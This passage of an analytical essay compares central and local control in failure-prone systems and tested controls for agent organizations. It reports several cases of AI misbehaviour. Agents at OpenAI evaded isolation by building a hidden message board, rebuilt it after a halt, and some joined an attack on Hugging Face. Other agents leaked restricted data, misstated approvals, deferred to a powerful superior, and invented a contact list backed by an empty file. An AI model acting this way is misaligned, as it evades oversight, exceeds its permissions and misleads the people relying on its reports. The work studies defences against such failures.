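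The Planner's speed helped cause the accident. The clean-up deletes plans that are many versions old, so the faster the Planner writes new plans, the sooner a delayed Enactor's plan is old enough to delete. If an Enactor falls two minutes behind while the Planner writes a plan every minute, the Enactor's plan is two versions old, and the clean-up may well leave it alone. At one plan every five seconds, it would be 24 versions old. These intervals are only illustrative, because AWS does not publish the real ones. An orchestrator that revises its plan every few seconds would have the same problem with an agent still carrying out an order from many revisions ago.

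Restoring the addresses did not end the outage, because other systems had failed in the meantime:

- **New virtual machines.** AWS's software for launching rented machines has to renew a lease on each physical server every few minutes, and needs DynamoDB to do it. Leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired before it could finish, and it put them back in the queue. AWS had no procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the servers, and by 5:28 the leases were back. This is the queue that grows without limit in the formula for a busy orchestrator.
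- **Network settings.** Settings for the new machines then piled up in a backlog, which AWS cleared by 10:36 a.m.
- **Load balancers.** These spread traffic over many machines and remove any that fail a health check. Some new machines went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed the check, passed it, and failed again. The software kept removing equipment that was healthy. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal.

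AWS was back to normal at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after the first fault. The load balancers' health checks, like the pause in E-mini trading, followed a simple rule that reacted to local readings. But the health checks removed capacity from a system that was already short of it, while the pause used up nothing that the market needed.

By 5:38 a.m. the engineers had also switched off the address system's Planner and Enactors in every AWS region, because the same race condition could have occurred in any of them. DynamoDB kept running in the other regions on its existing addresses. The center could stop planning for days without harm, and AWS finished turning the corrected system back on by October 28.

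### Why Google divided its central planner

Google's case covers several years of running B4, the private network that carries data between its data centers around the world. From the start, one central program decided how to divide the traffic among the routes. *B4* (2013), Google's first paper on the network, reports that this program drove links to nearly 100 percent of capacity. A program that has information on all the traffic can send some of it by longer routes and leave the short ones free for more urgent data, while routers that each choose the shortest path will crowd traffic onto the same links.

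*B4 and After* (Hong, Mandal et al., 2018) explains why Google's network became less reliable as it grew. Traffic increased a hundredfold in five years, and Google added capacity by building new sites next to old ones. The planner's computing time grew faster than the number of sites. When a link failed, the network lost the traffic on it until the planner found a new route, and these gaps became long enough to break Google's availability promises.

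A second weakness was that in the first version, from 2010, one controller ran all the switches at a site. Several times, a faulty controller disrupted all the traffic passing through its site.

Google grouped the switches at each site in the network into two to four large units and gave each unit its own controller, so that a faulty controller affects only the traffic through its unit. It also split planning into levels. The central planner now chooses routes between sites and separately works out how to spread traffic over the units within each site, while local controllers handle the individual switches.

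Planning in levels was much faster. A three-hop route through sites of four units each is one route on the map of sites but 64 (4 × 4 × 4) on a map of units. Hong and colleagues found that planning in levels takes 2 to 3 seconds, while planning everything on the detailed map takes 188 times as long, or 6 to 9 minutes. The most important traffic on B4 has a target of 99.99 percent availability, which allows about 4 minutes of failure in 30 days. If traffic were lost while the planner was working, a single run of the slower method would exceed that limit.

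Even 2 to 3 seconds is slow for a network, where engineers traditionally aim for local recovery within 50 milliseconds. Google therefore places backup routes on the switches in advance so that traffic can move to them quickly. If central planning goes wrong, operators can turn it off at the sites where traffic starts, and the network falls back on ordinary routing.

Central planning still has an advantage in that it can put changes in a safe order, which would be hard to do under local control. When Google's researchers tested updates within sites in an arbitrary order, about 2 percent of the intermediate steps sent traffic in loops and would have lost more than 38 percent of it. The planner avoids this by computing which unit has to change first, and nearly all updates need only one or two steps.

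Dividing the network took extra capacity, because units at the same site need links to one another so that traffic can get around a damaged unit. These links take up as much as 16 percent of a site's capacity. Without them, the simplified map would often show less capacity than the network has. The extra capacity is slack in Perrow's sense, and Google added it so that its planner could work with a simpler map.

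Hong and colleagues describe the overall result as a rise in availability from 99 to 99.99 percent, which would cut the time lost to failures from 432 minutes in 30 days to about 4. That rise is mostly a change in the availability Google promised. The measured time lost fell by a factor of 4 to 19, depending on the class of traffic. Not all of this large improvement came from dividing control, because Google also replaced much of its equipment and added backup routes over the same years.

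In *A Decentralized SDN Architecture for the WAN*, Krentsel, Saran and colleagues (2024) state that modern networks of this kind remain vulnerable to failure and propose a decentralized design. Their co-author Subhasree Mandal also worked on both of Google's B4 papers.

### What a faster center would have changed

The reports show how the damage grew and how long the correction took. They do not include a spread time in the strict sense, because none has a minute-by-minute count of the affected parts.

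| Case | How the damage grew | Time until a correction worked | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini, 2010 | 12.75 points in the steepest half second | About a second after the last plunge began, 13 minutes after the program started | An automatic pause |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About $2.5 million of unwanted positions a second | 45 minutes after the market opened, over two hours after the first e-mail | Staff stopped the orders |
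| AWS, 2025 | The whole region at once | 157 minutes for the addresses, over 14 hours for everything | Engineers, by hand |
| Google's B4 | All traffic on a failed link at once | 2 to 3 seconds to compute a new plan | Central replanning, with backup routes prepared in advance |

Google's network is the clearest support for fast central replanning. Its planner regularly handles failures in seconds and uses the links better than routers acting alone. But a broken link is a foreseen type of failure. With a nearly complete map and a fixed goal, the planner can calculate an answer without finding out why the link broke. This success is consistent with Perrow's chart, where central control suits fast, familiar trouble. The faulty site controllers are probably more relevant to his dilemma, because Google could contain them only by dividing authority.

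At Knight and AWS, the center helped spread the fault. Knight's staff extended it to seven more servers, and AWS's single regional plan allowed one deletion to cut off the whole region. In both cases the people in charge had enough authority but did not yet know what was wrong. Reading the e-mails promptly could have prevented Knight's loss. At AWS the damage reached its full extent immediately, so a faster response could only have shortened the outage.

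A simple local rule stopped the trouble in only one of the four cases, the E-mini. Knight's $2 million limit could have done the same if it had been connected. Both rules apply to an activity that can safely stop for a while. At AWS, engineers first put the system in a state that could not get worse, then studied the race condition for days. This suggests using rules that act at once to stop the spread, and a planner to search for the cause afterward.

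### What accidents cannot show

All four accounts exist because something failed, so they are poor evidence of how often central or local control fails. Howard said that AWS had used its locking method for years. If the Enactors had applied one plan a minute for five years, they would have completed about 2.6 million updates before the one that emptied the address list. Three independent controllers without a Planner might have failed more often or less often, but nobody ran that system for comparison.

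Successful rescues also leave less of a record. The E-mini pause had gone off several times before 2010, including during the 2008 financial crisis, but none of those pauses led to a public inquiry like the one into the crash. A planner that quietly found a fault in ten seconds would be even harder to find in incident reports.

Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The 97 e-mails at Knight seem impossible to miss now that everyone knows what Power Peg did. At AWS, the alarm that pointed to the cause was one of hundreds, and experienced engineers needed time to pick it out. An orchestrator might have read every alarm, but it would still have had to identify the one that mattered.

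None of the four systems was an organization of language-model agents. In November 2026 a cluster of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and others, but nobody has shown that they were linked or that AI caused them, according to the Associated Press. The four older systems are most informative about delay, stale orders and overloaded queues, which affect any program that acts on shared equipment, and less informative about judgment. An Enactor could not detect that an empty address list made no sense, but a language-model agent might have refused to install one if it had taken a few seconds to look.

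## Design proposals that loosen the coupling

Perrow's dilemma applies only to systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, so an owner can also avoid it by changing the system. If a failure in one part cannot quickly reach the others, nobody has to choose between obeying instantly and searching freely for the cause. *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) proposed splitting dangerous systems into units joined by monitored links. Perrow accepted that this would make them less efficient, and he preferred clumsy but robust designs to elegant but sensitive ones. He also wanted safety measures designed in from the start, because devices added later cause a disproportionate share of accidents.

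Leveson and colleagues think engineers have more freedom than Perrow's chart implies. American nuclear plants resemble one another because the country historically mandated one basic design, and plants elsewhere differ. Leveson and colleagues also treat coupling as a source of complexity, since more dependencies between parts can create more ways for a system to surprise its operators. If they are right, looser coupling eases both of Perrow's problems. Williams and Yampolskiy, by contrast, thought that decentralizing would trade one problem for the other.

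Looser coupling also changes who can safely make decisions. Leveson and colleagues argue that people making local decisions need information about the whole system, unless its designers have separated the parts so that each decision affects only its own part. By the same logic, an agent in a well-separated system could make its own decisions without an orchestrator's view of the whole system.

These arguments rest on reasoning and on examples such as air traffic control. The table lists mechanisms that could loosen coupling in agent organizations and shows whether anyone has tested them with agents.

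| Mechanism | Main effect | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate workspaces | Fewer unforeseen interactions until agents merge their work | Conflicts appear late | Tests, with mixed results |
| Limits on rate | Longer spread time | Slower work at busy times | Mostly reasoning |
| Limits on scope | Fewer unforeseen interactions | Less capable agents | Tests |
| Staged release | Longer spread time | Hours of waiting | Reasoning |
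| Reversible actions | Shorter response time | Repeated work, delays before final steps | Tests of one method |
| Automatic pauses | Shorter response time | Healthy work may stop too | Tests |
| A right to stop for every agent | Shorter response time | False stops | Reasoning and field studies |

### Separate workspaces

Most developers who run large agent teams give the agents separate copies of the files and merge the changes later. Test results differ on how much this helps. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared separate copies with a single workspace in which a manager told the agents which files to leave alone. Agents with separate copies scored 59.1 percent on completing software libraries, against 56.1 percent for agents in the single workspace, and 63.3 percent against 55.5 percent on reproducing research papers.

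Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, repeated the library comparison and found little difference (63.8 and 65.4 percent). They argue that separate copies only postpone conflicts until the merge, when agents have already committed to incompatible designs. Their system, STORM, puts all the agents in one workspace and tracks the version of every file. If any file that an agent has read has since changed, STORM rejects the agent's next edit and shows it the current version. This shortens response time, because the agent learns of a conflict at the first bad edit. STORM's pass rate was 82.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With two other models, it beat separate copies by 13 and 19 points, but a single agent did slightly better than STORM.

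Separate copies of a project may also be less independent than they look. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the copies share one folder of version history. If a user lets the program run a command without asking in one copy, that approval usually applies in every copy.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a much worse case at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI meant to isolate agents from one another during security tests, but they all had access to the same software repository and used it as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

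### Limits on rate and scope

A rate limit caps how often an agent may act or how much it may spend. If each of the three programs in the online shop could retry no more than 10 percent of its requests, the load on the database would rise by at most a third (1.1³ ≈ 1.33) instead of 27-fold. *SPOQ* (2026) describes a runaway agent that used about $15 of computing before anyone noticed. The paper proposes a budget that triggers a warning at 80 percent, slows the agent at 90 and stops it at 100, but the proposal rests on reasoning from that incident. *ContinuityBench* (2026) ran a narrower test, in which requests moved from a failed AI provider to a backup. Retries flooded the backup's quota, and random, growing waits between retries helped.

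Limits on scope restrict what an agent may access. An agent that delegates work can usually pass on only permissions it already has, and preferably fewer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that tighter limits also reduce what the agent can accomplish.

Limiting each agent does not guarantee that the organization as a whole stays within its limits. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five simulated office workflows and ran them 1,158 times on ten models. In one workflow, five service agents could each compensate the same customer up to their own limit, while company policy capped the total. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. The agents could look up earlier payments, but they did so less often when the researchers put them under more pressure to perform.

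The other four workflows failed where work passed from one agent to another or where one had power over another:

- **Delegation.** An agent asked a specialist with wider access for information. In 70 of 90 runs, the answer included restricted details that the person asking had no right to see. The specialist could have checked what that person was allowed to see, but never did.
- **Handoffs.** In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to a customer misstated whether the company had approved a discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval.
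- **Routing.** In 149 of 240 runs, a contract went to a reviewer who lacked the policy documents needed to judge it.
- **Review.** When an intern wrongly blamed a supplier for an incident, 1.7 percent of the official reports repeated the error. When a vice president with power over the reviewing agent made the same claim, 20 percent did.

The review result bears on Perrow's argument that obedience and searching conflict. Agents facing the powerful vice president opened fewer records before deciding, though no one had ordered them to stop searching. In a follow-up of 48 runs, power over the reviewer raised errors by 25 points while the title alone did not, though so few runs leave some doubt (p = 0.07).

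Of the changes Ma and colleagues tried in the routing workflow, adding slack by removing time pressure helped most, both in sending contracts to the right reviewer and in finding the decisive flaw.

Ma and colleagues designed these workflows to allow the failures, so the failure rates do not show how often companies experience them. When each delegated request carried the permissions of the person who made it, restricted information leaked in none of 20 new runs, and the agents still did the task. Across all five repaired workflows, the original failure recurred in 3 of 100 runs. New audits of the 100 runs also produced 30 other findings, two of them only suspicions. The researchers retested the repairs on only one model.

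### Staged release and reversible actions

Under staged release, a change reaches a small share of customers first and the rest only after a period without trouble. A fault takes longer to spread because it cannot reach the remaining customers until the next stage. The waiting also delays releases, so thirty changes released ten minutes apart take nearly five hours.

A short trial can also miss the interactions that matter most. The three retries do no harm until the database slows down. If it slows briefly twice a day, a ten-minute trial has only about a 1.4 percent chance (20 minutes out of 1,440) of including a slowdown. Engineers can raise that chance by slowing the database on purpose. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend introducing such faults, including delayed responses and contradictory results, and starting with few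 agents and few permitted actions.

Reversible actions shorten response time because an organization can undo a change before it knows what went wrong. But rolling back the agents does not undo what they have done outside their own software. Zhan and colleagues tested a rollback feature in LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents. It stopped every faulty action after the alert but preserved only 16 percent of the healthy work. The agents reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions on outside systems. Some actions, such as payments, do harm when repeated. When nobody can undo an action, the owner can only delay it so that someone has time to cancel.

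### Pauses that spare healthy work

An automatic pause stops activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, as the exchange's software did during the 2010 crash. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiers of pauses for large populations of agents but does not test them. A sudden rise in transactions might first trigger higher fees or rate limits for the fastest agents and, in the worst case, a halt to all non-essential activity until someone has classified the problem.

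Airlock, a system built by Zhan and colleagues, is a tested way to loosen coupling in agent organizations. Software on each machine handles every message and outside action, and records which agent read which output. When an alert identifies a faulty output, a central coordinator uses these records to find every agent that has used it, directly or through others. The coordinator can then pause all those agents, or withdraw only particular permissions, such as the right to switch lamps, and let the agents go on with other work.

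The second option begins with a broad block. The coordinator waits until every machine has confirmed the block and sent its records, then lifts the parts it does not need. In the main tests this took a median of 0.18 seconds. The search for the exact boundary happens after the faulty actions have stopped, so it no longer has to finish before the failure spreads.

Zhan and colleagues compared these options with the controls in A2A, Google's system for connecting agents, in 42 runs with a faulty output.

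| Control | Runs with no faulty action after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, pause every affected agent | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, withdraw selected permissions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Canceling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. In a second test, language-model agents prepared real rooms from a calendar that contained a false booking. Airlock could either pause every affected agent or withdraw permissions, and neither option allowed a wrong lamp command or announcement after the alert. Pausing left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while withdrawing permissions let the assistant answer five correctly.

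In the main comparisons behind these results, the researchers supplied an alert that named the faulty output, though in a separate test built-in detectors caught 35 of 36 cases in which agents exceeded their permissions or time limits. *OrchestraBench* (2026) has a similar limitation. Hidden errors spread further in longer chains of agents, and a language model that chose the next step contained most of them, but mainly because it received a trustworthy signal about which earlier work was sound. The online shop has no such signal, because each of the three retries is correct and there is no faulty output to trace.

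Airlock also depends on a central log. When the researchers spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, the log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and 21 of 22 runs had at least one faulty action after the alert. A failure that starts in one part and doubles its reach every 10 seconds would affect about 37 parts in 52 seconds.

### A right to stop without a right to launch

An agent organization can copy the sailor's right to call off a landing by letting every agent halt a release while only the orchestrator or a person can start one. This shortens response time because an agent that notices a problem does not have to wait for permission to act.

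Letting every agent stop the work can cause false stops. If each of thirty agents independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly halting the work in a given hour, the chance of at least one false stop in that hour is 26 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰). Letting an agent stop only the work that depends on its own part would reduce the damage, but could miss a failure that has already spread. Controlling the launch of new agents matters just as much, because at OpenAI newly started agents rebuilt the message board after the halt.

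### The Australian framework

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their framework for the Australian government in August 2026. It covers agents within one organization, agents from several organizations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. Three of the conditions it treats as risks are close to Perrow's concerns.

*Throughput beyond human review.* Agents can act faster than people can check them, and tired reviewers start to approve everything. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Automatic rules can handle minor, reversible actions, while people review those that are serious or irreversible. Reviewers should also be able to stop agents and roll back their work. The owner should plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

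Authority should narrow each time one agent delegates to another, and agents should check it again before every sensitive action. Stopping an orchestrator should stop the agents it started, and agents should expire after a set time in case the stop signal fails.

State is scattered across the agents, so no single record covers everything that happened. The recommended remedies are complete logs, a separate identity for every running agent, fixed forms instead of free text for handoffs, and labels that show where shared files came from.

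Reid and colleagues illustrate the last remedy with a public 2025 experiment in which four agents were organizing an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people kept telling them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake.

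The framework draws on published research and consultation with industry rather than on tests of the controls by its authors. Its advice on delegation has the best support, because the EAIR repair put part of it into practice. The limits on reviewers' workload rest on older research about how people trust automation, and the idea of slowing agents to their reviewers' pace is based only on reasoning.

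### Objections and replies

**Controls add parts, and therefore complexity.** Airlock has about 26,000 lines of code and a single coordinator that everything else depends on. When the researchers left out one kind of label from its procedure, faulty actions got through in 31 of 400 simulated runs. The backup AI provider that was flooded with retries was also a safety measure. Perrow worried about add-on devices for the same reason, and Leveson and colleagues agree that backups and protection systems are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe.

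They reply that many better methods remove something from the system. The shop could allow retries in only one of its three programs, so a click causes at most 3 requests instead of 27. This needs no new monitor and leaves fewer interactions to understand. The objection is therefore strong against Airlock and other monitoring systems but weak against simpler designs.

**Competition rewards removing slack.** A company that releases its changes over five hours may lose to one that releases them all at once. Organizations also tend to use safety margins to move faster. Leveson and colleagues note that managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* partly because they trusted a backup seal. Similarly, OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a mode that runs without approvals because a sandbox limits the damage the tool can do.

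Slack can slow work less than it appears to. Airlock added a fraction of a second to each handoff, but whole jobs took within 8.5 percent of the time they took on A2A. Leveson and colleagues modeled a NASA program and found that rushing development would shorten the schedule by less than 2 percent, because engineers would have to redo more work. A model of one government program is weak evidence about software firms, however. Where slack does lose customers, Reid and colleagues think voluntary restraint will fail, because agents that hold back from a shared resource lose out to those that do not. They want the rules of the shared system to impose quotas and pauses on everyone, which works only if someone has authority over all the competitors.

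**Some tasks are coupled by nature.** A chemical reaction can't be paused, and some programs consist of parts that all depend on each other. Liu and colleagues found that even narrowly assigned coding tasks often overlapped, and that the overlap increased with the number of agents.

Leveson and colleagues answer that designers can still choose what they build around a process they cannot change. STORM's advantage over separate copies was largest in projects whose files depended heavily on one another, so frequent checks can help where separation fails. But those checks only work if an agent can wait and try again, which a live emergency may not allow. Redesigning the step in advance has a better chance of working. The online shop could accept an order immediately and charge the card an hour later, so that a slow database delays the charges instead of blocking customers. Some cards would then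 fail after the shop had promised the goods.
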